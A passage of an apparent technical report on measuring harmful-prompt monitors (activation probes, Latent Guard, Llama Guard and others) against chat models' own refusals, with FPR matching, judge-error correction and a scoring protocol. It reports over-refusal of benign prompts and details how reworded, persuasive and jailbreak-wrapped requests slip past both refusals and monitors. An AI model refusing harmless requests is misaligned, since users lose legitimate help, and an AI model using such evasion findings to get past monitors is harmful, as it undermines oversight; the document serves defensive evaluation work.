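In a small follow-up, a five-week student project from January 2026, Wiryadi translated the test sets into Indonesian without retraining the probes. The mean AUROC fell only slightly further, from 0.905 to 0.896 on Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.897 to 0.887 on Google's Gemma 3 12B. The harm probes in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* lost far more, but they were tested on harder benign prompts.

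The mean AUROC of 0.916 is evidence that the signal carries over from synthetic to mostly real text. The test sets were easier than live traffic, though, because McKenzie and colleagues removed ambiguous examples. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so the probes may partly have learned to match its labels rather than to detect high stakes, although people who checked a sample mostly agreed with the labels. The researchers also chose the probe design using development samples from four of the six datasets. On one of the remaining two, the probes beat every comparison classifier except the prompted Llama-3.3-70B, but on the other they did worse than nearly all of them.

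The AUROC also does not show whether a threshold set on the synthetic data would keep its FPR on the new datasets. With the FPR fixed at 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases, against 55% for the best language-model monitor. The ranking of the detectors also depended on the measure, since the probes had a higher mean AUROC than a prompted Llama-3.1-8B but a lower TPR at a 1% FPR.

McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither the probes nor most of the language-model monitors could work alone where false positives directly affect users. They suggest using the probes as a first filter at an FPR of 20% to 40%, with a stronger classifier checking what they flag. The study does not show whether the probes would outperform a model's refusals, because it compared them with other classifiers. When a prompted model refused to classify an example, the researchers compared the probabilities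 of two fixed answers instead.

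## Running a fair comparison between a probe and the model's refusals

Mishra and colleagues, at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, compared activation-based detectors with the refusals of the models they monitor. Their preprint covers 15 open chat models from Meta, Alibaba, Google and AI2, none with more than 32 billion parameters. They used the rule in the previous section to match each detector's FPR to that of its model's refusals, then counted the harmful prompts each detector flagged.

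### Detectors against refusals on reworded prompts

On prompts like those in the training data, every activation-based detector had an AUROC of at least 0.998, so their scores were too close to compare. The researchers therefore used 2,248 existing requests that had been reworded to suggest the wrong class. Of the 1,712 harmful prompts, 662 contain slang, misspellings or other surface changes, 750 put the request inside a persuasive argument, and 300 have jailbreak-style wrappers. The 536 benign prompts are 300 harmless requests in the same kind of wrapper and 236 ordinary instructions with one or two words that sound violent or criminal.

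The study covered 19 detector designs at two positions each, for a total of 38 detectors per model. Zhao and colleagues had compared the same two positions, the end of the user's instruction and the last token before the reply. The designs included Latent Guard, linear probes, small neural networks, and several directions built to track refusal. The training sets ranged from 100 to 2,000 prompts per class.

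The median model refused 4.5% of the benign prompts and 32.1% of the harmful ones. The table gives medians over the 15 models, with each detector's threshold set to match its model's refusal FPR. The last column counts the models whose 95% interval for the gain lies entirely above zero, and those whose interval lies entirely below.

| Detector | What it reads | Harmful prompts caught | Median gain over refusals (points) | Clear gains / clear losses |
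|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard | End of instruction | 22.5% | −10.2 | 0 / 13 |
| Linear probe, 2,000 per class | End of instruction | 31.5% | −2.0 | 1 / 1 |
| Small neural network, 2,000 per class | End of instruction | 36.0% | +2.2 | 2 / 2 |
| Latent Guard | Just before the reply | 43.9% | +7.4 | 12 / 0 |
| Linear probe, 2,000 per class | Just before the reply | 30.1% | −2.5 | 1 / 7 |
| Word-count classifier | Text | 23.9% | −11.7 | 1 / 11 |
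| Logistic regression on sentence embeddings | Text | 32.7% | −0.4 | 2 / 1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 39.5% | +6.8 | 9 / 2 |

Latent Guard's median gain over the model's refusals just before the reply is 7.4 points, which is smaller than the difference between the median detection and refusal rates, 43.9 − 32.1 = 11.8 points. The two medians come from different models. Gemma-3-27B has the median refusal rate of 32.1%, and its detector gained 16.3 points. Qwen2.5-7B has the median gain, with 25.5% of harmful prompts refused by the model and 32.9% caught by its detector. The gain has to be computed within each model before taking the median, since the question is whether a detector improves on its own model's refusals.

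Comparing the probes with classifiers that read only the text shows whether the activations add anything. Both were trained on the same prompts, so a difference in results comes from the representation. At the end of the instruction, the linear probe's AUROC exceeded that of logistic regression on sentence embeddings by a median of only 0.015, and the two caught about the same share of harmful prompts. With 500 training prompts per class, the best activation-based detector had an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.80 for the embedding classifier.

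The activations did help on harmful requests inside persuasive arguments. There the linear probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than the embedding classifier's, and the advantage was clear in all 15 models, although it required 2,000 training prompts per class.

An independently trained text classifier is another useful control. Llama Guard 3 did better than Latent Guard at the end of the instruction in every model, although Zhao and colleagues had reported it to be comparable or weaker. Jev, TypeSafe's hosted commercial classifier, caught 66.8% of the harmful prompts at the refusals' FPR and beat the refusals of all 15 models. It needs a separate call for every prompt, and TypeSafe has published neither its size nor its training data, so its result mainly shows that there is much room for improvement on these prompts.

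### Where a gain over refusals comes from

A detector and a model can each catch harmful prompts that the other misses. At equal FPR, the gain is the difference between the two:

gain = (share answered) × (share of those caught) − (share refused) × (share of those missed)

where all the shares refer to harmful prompts. Take 1,000 harmful prompts and Latent Guard just before the reply. Gemma-3-27B refuses 321 of them. The detector misses 6% of those, or 19 prompts, and catches 27% of the 679 that the model answers, or 183. The net gain is 164 prompts, about 16 points. Llama-3-8B refuses 637, and its detector misses 76 of them and catches only 44 of the other 363, so it does about 3 points worse than the refusals. A model that already refuses most harmful prompts leaves the detector little to add and much to lose.

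A gain does not show that the detector detects harm independently of the model. To test this, Mishra and colleagues compared models in pairs, using the prompts that only one of the two refused. They computed the AUROC of each model's detector for that model's own refusals, added the two AUROCs and subtracted 1. The result is 1 if each detector exactly copies its own model's decisions, and 0 if both detectors rank the prompts in the same order, because that ranking agrees with one model's refusals as much as it disagrees with the other's.

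Latent Guard had a median of 0.05 at the end of the instruction and 0.42 just before the reply. The graded refusal score from the previous section, which comes directly from the model's plan, had 0.49. The 38 detectors fell into two groups. Those with a value of 0.18 or less gained at most about 3 points over the refusals, while those with 0.25 or more gained 4 to 10 points. On these prompts, only detectors that tracked the model's own decision clearly beat its refusals.

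For linear probes trained on harm labels and applied just before the reply, the median gain fell from 8.2 points with 100 prompts per class to 3.2 with 500 and −2.5 with 2,000, as the probes' scores moved away from the model's decision. This also suggests that the activations there don't hold a separate and better judgment of harm, since more labels should have helped if they did.

The detectors that outperform the models' refusals also miss many of the harmful requests that the models answer. Of the 750 harmful requests inside persuasive arguments, each of three models examined in detail answered between 366 and 568 that Llama Guard 3 and Latent Guard, at both positions, also missed.

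The study did not test probes that pool many tokens, the kind that Google and Anthropic use, so it could have missed a judgment of harm spread over several tokens.

### How the benign set decides the winner

The results so far are based on a threshold set on all 536 benign prompts. When Mishra and colleagues set it on only one of the two benign groups, some comparisons reversed. The table gives the median gain over refusals in points.

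| Detector | All benign prompts | Harmless requests in jailbreak-style wrappers | Harmless requests with alarming words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard, end of instruction | −10.2 | −13.8 | −2.2 |
| Linear probe, end of instruction | −2.0 | −7.9 | +47.1 |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | +7.4 | +9.5 | +11.4 |
| Linear probe, just before the reply | −2.5 | −11.3 | +50.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | +6.8 | +6.4 | +3.1 |

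The linear probes were trained on 2,000 prompts per class. Their harmless examples came largely from over-refusal benchmarks, so the probes learned to give low scores to requests that sound alarming but are harmless. A threshold can therefore be very low and still flag only 4% of these prompts, which explains the 47-point lead of the probe at the end of the instruction.

At the same threshold, the probe flags 59% of the harmless requests in jailbreak-style wrappers, while the models refuse 4% of them. Over both benign groups together, it flags roughly 35%. A service would benefit from the probe if its benign users write alarming but plain requests, but it would see the 59% false-positive rate if they paste in elaborate role-play instructions.

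Calibrating on ordinary prompts also makes the probe look more robust to jailbreaks than it is. With thresholds set to match the models' refusal rates on plain harmless prompts (median 1%), the linear probe flagged 72% of the answered requests inside persuasive arguments and 79% of those in jailbreak-style wrappers, but it also flagged 35% of the reworded benign prompts.

An average over all harmful prompts also depends on how many of each kind the test contains. The models refused only 4.7% of requests inside persuasive arguments, and most of the activation-based detectors caught more. The models refused 64.8% of requests with surface changes, and most detectors that read activations at the end of the instruction caught fewer.

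### Labelling the refusals

The comparison also needs a rule for deciding which replies count as refusals. Errors in that rule move the model's operating point in either direction, and they also move the probe's threshold, because it is set to match the model's FPR.

Phrase matching takes the least compute of the rules for detecting refusals. Mishra and colleagues used the list of refusal phrases from Latent Guard, then had a separate language model check 264 replies to harmful prompts from three of the models. Of the 135 replies that phrase matching counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help (10%, with a 95% interval of 6% to 16%). Most of the others were partial or sanitised replies, or refusals in words that were not on the list.

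The models' refusal rates on harmful prompts understate how often harm is prevented. At the median, phrase matching counts 68% of harmful prompts as answered, but if 10% of those answers give harmful help, only about 7% of harmful prompts lead to harm. Part of a detector's apparent gain then comes from flagging replies that were already harmless.

Phrase matching also counts some answers as refusals. When requests were embedded in persuasive arguments, only 17 of the 39 responses it matched were real refusals, because models often apologised and then gave partial help. OLMoE-1B-7B, a small AI2 model, began ordinary answers with "As an AI", which matches a phrase on the refusal list.

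*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applied eight labelling methods to the same replies, which Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B gave to 520 harmful requests with an added jailbreak suffix. One of the researchers labelled all 1,040 replies by hand and counted 48 as successful attacks. Phrase matching missed 7 of these and wrongly counted 27 others, so 41 of the 68 replies it called answers (60%) were harmful, compared with 10% in the other audit. The two audits used different definitions of harm, but the gap is large enough that an error rate from one set of prompts should not be applied to another.

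A judge model reads the whole reply and labels it according to written instructions. In one comparison of labeling methods, GPT-4o with explicit criteria and a yes-or-no answer performed best, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 against human labels (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). OpenAI's moderation classifier scored 0.21, partly because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. With a judge that gives scores from 1 to 5, raising the cutoff for a successful attack from 3 to 5 lowered the attack success rate from 4.6% to 1.3%.

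Partial answers cause much of the difficulty in judging replies. For *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two raters labelled 240 replies and called 108 of them ambiguous or partial. On the other 132, GPT-4o matched the human label 103 times and Llama Guard matched it 102 times. The sample was chosen to include many replies on which automatic judges disagreed, so agreement on a random sample would probably be higher.

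#### Correcting for a judge's errors

If an operator knows how often a judge errs, a standard formula corrects the measured rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the relation as

*p* = *q*₁ · θ + (1 − *q*₀) · (1 − θ)

Here θ is the true share of refusals, *p* the share that the judge reports, *q*₁ the share of real refusals that it labels correctly, and *q*₀ the share of real answers that it labels correctly. Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

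θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating *q*₀ and *q*₁ from a sample that people have labelled.

The model from the previous section refuses 70% of harmful and 2% of benign requests, according to a judge. If the judge recognises 90% of real refusals and mistakes 1% of real answers for refusals, the corrected rates are 77.5% and 1.1%. The running example's probe must then match an FPR of 1.1% instead of 2%, which lowers its TPR from 61% to 52%. The model's lead grows from 9 points to about 26. Most of the drop in the probe's TPR comes from the judge's 1% error on benign replies, because the benign refusal rate is so small that a few wrong labels can double it.

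*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1 is small. The benign refusal rate is also hard to correct because a judge that makes no mistakes on 100 hand-checked answers could still have an error rate of up to 3%, which is more than the 2% refusal rate being corrected. Reading every benign refusal by hand is more reliable, and at about 24 per model it takes little time. Someone should also read a sample of the benign replies labelled as answers, to find refusals that the judge missed.

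#### Repeated samples

Chat models usually choose words with some randomness, so a model can refuse a request on one attempt and answer it on the next. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four open models on 876 harmful prompts, with 20 replies per prompt across four temperatures (temperature controls the randomness). A judge labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. The label varied across the 20 replies for 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model. On Llama 3.1 8B, the label from a single reply matched the label from many samples 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.

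Part of the variation in labels comes from the judge. Two judges agreed on 89.1% of the labels, with a kappa of 0.62. Even at temperature 0, 5% to 12% of prompts changed label between runs, which Larsen attributes to small numerical differences on the GPUs and to the judge.

With several replies per prompt, the measured refusal rate depends on when a prompt counts as refused. If a model answers a harmful request 10% of the time, the chance of at least one answer in eight tries is 57%. Counting a prompt as answered if any reply answers it suits a threat model in which the attacker can retry. This rule gives the refusals a lower TPR than averaging over replies would. It also gives them a lower FPR, because a benign request that the model refuses half of the time will almost always get an answer in eight tries. The harmful and benign prompts need the same rule. For users who ask only once, the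 average share of refused replies is the better measure.

### Recall on the requests that the model answers

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, divided 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks by whether the model would answer them. Language models rewrote the requests so that each had versions at three levels of directness, all asking for the same thing, and people checked a sample of the rewrites. A request counted as answered if a judge found harmful assistance in at least one of eight replies. Google's Gemma-4-31B answered 12 of the requests at the bluntest level, 71 at the middle one and 340 at the softest.

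This judging was stricter than phrase matching. The model refused the bluntest version of 344 requests but answered a softer one. For 297 of these requests, two automatic graders agreed that at least one answer was harmful, and two human annotators rated nearly all of a sample of 200 answers harmful. When the annotators disagreed with the compliance judge, they had usually found harmful assistance where the judge had not, so the number of answered requests is probably an undercount.

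Karne set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 benign WildChat prompts and left it unchanged across the three levels. The linear probe was trained on 3,000 prompts from another dataset and read the last token of the request.

| Wording | AUROC of the linear probe | Refused requests flagged | Answered requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softest | 0.91 | 67% | 21% |
| Middle | 0.98 | 84% | 35% |
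| Bluntest | 1.00 | 95% | 58% (of 12) |

At the softest wording, the probe flagged requests the model refused at three times the rate of those it answered. The AUROC of 0.91 does not show this difference because it pools both groups and compares them with benign traffic. A probe with better attention to individual tokens did no better (it flagged 71% of refused requests and 22% of answered ones), and neither did Latent Guard (66% and 24%).

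The reason seems to be that the model and the probe react to the same thing. The activations of softly worded requests were closer to those of harmless text, and those of the requests that the model answered were closest. The same pattern appeared when four text classifiers monitored Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, except that one classifier caught refused and answered requests at about the same rate when the wording was softest. This fits the other study's finding that a detector and its model share blind spots, although Karne reached it with a different design and mostly different prompts.

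Looser thresholds narrowed the gap but did not close it. At an FPR of 10%, the linear probe still flagged refused requests 1.4 times as often as answered ones. It missed 107 of the 344 requests whose answer depended on the wording, compared with 270 at an FPR of 1%. The results also depended on which benign traffic was used to set the thresholds. Thresholds set on WildChat flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of benign prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of real users' chats. With a new threshold set for a 1% FPR on that collection, the linear probe missed 326 of the 344 requests.

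Karne's results show what a probe adds to the model's own refusals, but we can't tell from them whether the probe or the refusals work better at a matched FPR, because Karne does not report how many benign prompts the model refused.

### Scoring refusals and a probe together

In a deployed system the probe runs in addition to the refusals, and a request is stopped if either of them catches it. For harmful requests, the combined TPR is

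TPR of the refusals + (share answered) × (share of those that the probe flags)

The same sum over benign requests gives the combined FPR, which is the share of benign requests that the model refuses, the probe flags, or both. A request that is both refused and flagged counts once, so the probe's own FPR overstates what the probe adds when the two overlap. If the model refuses 2% of benign requests and the probe flags 1%, the combined FPR ranges from 2%, if the model refuses every request the probe flags, to 3%, if it refuses none of them.

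We can calculate the combined TPR from the share of flagged requests in each group, which Karne reports for the softest wording. The model alone stopped 307 of the 647 requests, or 47%.

| Monitor at a 1% FPR | What it reads | Flagged, all requests | Flagged, answered requests | Stopped by model or monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Activations | 43% | 21% | 58% |
| Attention probe | Activations | 45% | 22% | 59% |
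| Latent Guard | Activations | 44% | 24% | 60% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 15% | 4% | 50% |
| Qwen3Guard | Text | 40% | 26% | 61% |
| WildGuard | Text | 54% | 47% | 72% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Text | 59% | 55% | 76% |

On its own, the linear probe catches more requests than Qwen3Guard, a text classifier from Alibaba, but it catches fewer of those that the model doesn't already stop. The probe raises the combined TPR by 11 points, compared with 25 for WildGuard and 29 for gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter safety model. The large text models take far more compute to run, which makes them a demanding comparison, but Qwen3Guard has only eight billion parameters, about a quarter as many as the model it protects.

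Dividing the added false alarms by the added catches helps an operator judge whether a detector is worth adding. If one request in a thousand is harmful and has the softest wording, the linear probe on its own raises about 23 false alarms per catch. For each catch that the model would have missed, the probe raises up to 90 false alarms and WildGuard up to 40. These two figures are upper limits because the model may refuse some of the flagged benign requests anyway.

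Detectors that follow the model's decision probably overlap most with its refusals of benign requests. In one example from Mishra and colleagues, Qwen3-8B refused a harmless request for a plan to "assassinate procrastination", and only the detector just before the reply also flagged it. Such a detector adds few new false alarms but may also catch few of the harmful prompts that the model answers. At the same FPR as the refusals, Latent Guard just before the reply caught 18% of the harmful prompts that the median model answered, Llama Guard 3 caught 19%, and the graded refusal score caught 6%.

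These comparisons suggest two controls for a combined system: a text classifier and the graded refusal score. The classifier's threshold should be set so that it adds as many false alarms as the probe. The refusal score is needed because an operator could get some of the probe's gain by blocking requests that the model nearly refused. A probe is worth adding for its accuracy only if it beats both controls, but one that matches the text classifier may still be worth adding because it uses almost no compute.

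A fair comparison between combined monitors and a single monitor also requires matching their false-positive rates (FPRs). Karne tried all 21 pairs of the seven monitors. With each monitor's threshold set for a 1% FPR, the best pair missed 108 of the 344 requests whose answer depended on the wording, while the best single monitor missed 153. But the pair had an FPR of 1.8%, and at that rate the best single monitor missed 116.

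When the thresholds were raised so that each pair flagged 1% in total, stopping a request when either monitor flagged it never beat the best single monitor, and averaging the two scores helped for only one pair. In 15 of the 21 pairs, the two monitors missed the same requests more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Some of these figures are noisy because gpt-oss-safeguard gives scores so close to 1 that its verdict changed between runs for 17% to 25% of requests.

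### Uncertainty in the gain

The typical model in the first comparison refused only about 24 of the 536 benign prompts, so the 95% interval for its FPR is 3.0% to 6.6%. Qwen2.5-14B refused only 7, which gives an interval of 0.6% to 2.7%.

Mishra and colleagues include this error in their intervals by bootstrapping and choosing a new threshold for each resample. Keeping the threshold fixed would make the result look much more certain.

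For a median model, with Latent Guard applied just before the reply, sampling error from the 1,712 harmful prompts alone gives an interval about 3.4 points wide. The published intervals, which use a new threshold each time, have a median width of 8.5 points. For Qwen2.5-7B, the gain was 7.4 points, but the interval runs from −1.2 to +11.9, which includes zero.

If the test contains several versions of each request, the bootstrap should resample whole requests. Karne keeps the three wordings of a request together. Mishra and colleagues resample single prompts, although many of their harmful prompts are probably rewrites of the same request, so their intervals may be somewhat too narrow. Averaging over 15 models does not remove this problem, because all the models saw the same prompts.

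### A scoring protocol

The following steps produce a comparison that an operator can check and repeat.

1. Fix the model's system prompt, temperature and reply length, and the probe's layer, tokens and weights.
2. Collect harmful and benign prompts that played no part in training. Keep each kind of benign prompt in its own group, and include the kinds that the service receives. Aim for at least 50 benign refusals in total.
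3. Generate one reply per prompt at temperature 0, or at least three at the temperature in use and more if it is high. Apply the same rule for "refused" to harmful and benign prompts.
4. Label every reply with a judge model as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer, and grade the full and partial answers to harmful prompts for harm.
5. Read every benign refusal, and a random sample of 100 or more replies from each of the other groups. Correct the labels or the rates.
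6. Compute the FPR and TPR of the refusals for each group of prompts.
7. Set the probe's threshold to flag as many benign prompts as the model refuses, once for all benign prompts and once for each group. At each threshold, record the gain and the FPR on the other groups.
8. Divide the gain into answered prompts that the probe catches and refused prompts that it misses.
9. Repeat steps 7 and 8 for a text classifier trained on the same prompts, an independent text classifier and the graded refusal score.
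10. Score the combined system. Choose an added FPR, such as 1%, and set each detector's threshold so that the benign prompts it flags and the model answers make up that share.
11. Bootstrap the whole calculation by request, with a new threshold in each round, and use the same draws for every detector so that their differences can be compared directly.

The thresholds in steps 7 and 10 come from the test prompts, which is acceptable for a comparison because every detector gets the same advantage. A threshold for actual use needs a separate calibration set.

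| Quantity | What to report |
|---|---|
| Refusals | FPR and TPR with counts for each group of prompts, the temperature, the replies per prompt and the rule for "refused" |
| Labels | The judge's instructions and cutoff, the number of replies read by hand and the errors found, separately for harmful and benign prompts |
| Matched comparison | The gain with its interval for each benign group, and the probe's FPR on the groups that did not set the threshold |
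| Source of the gain | The share of answered prompts caught, the share of refused prompts missed, and how many of the caught ones led to a harmful answer |
| Controls | The same figures for the text classifiers and the graded refusal score |
| Combined system | The added FPR, the added TPR, and the added false alarms per added catch at a stated prevalence |
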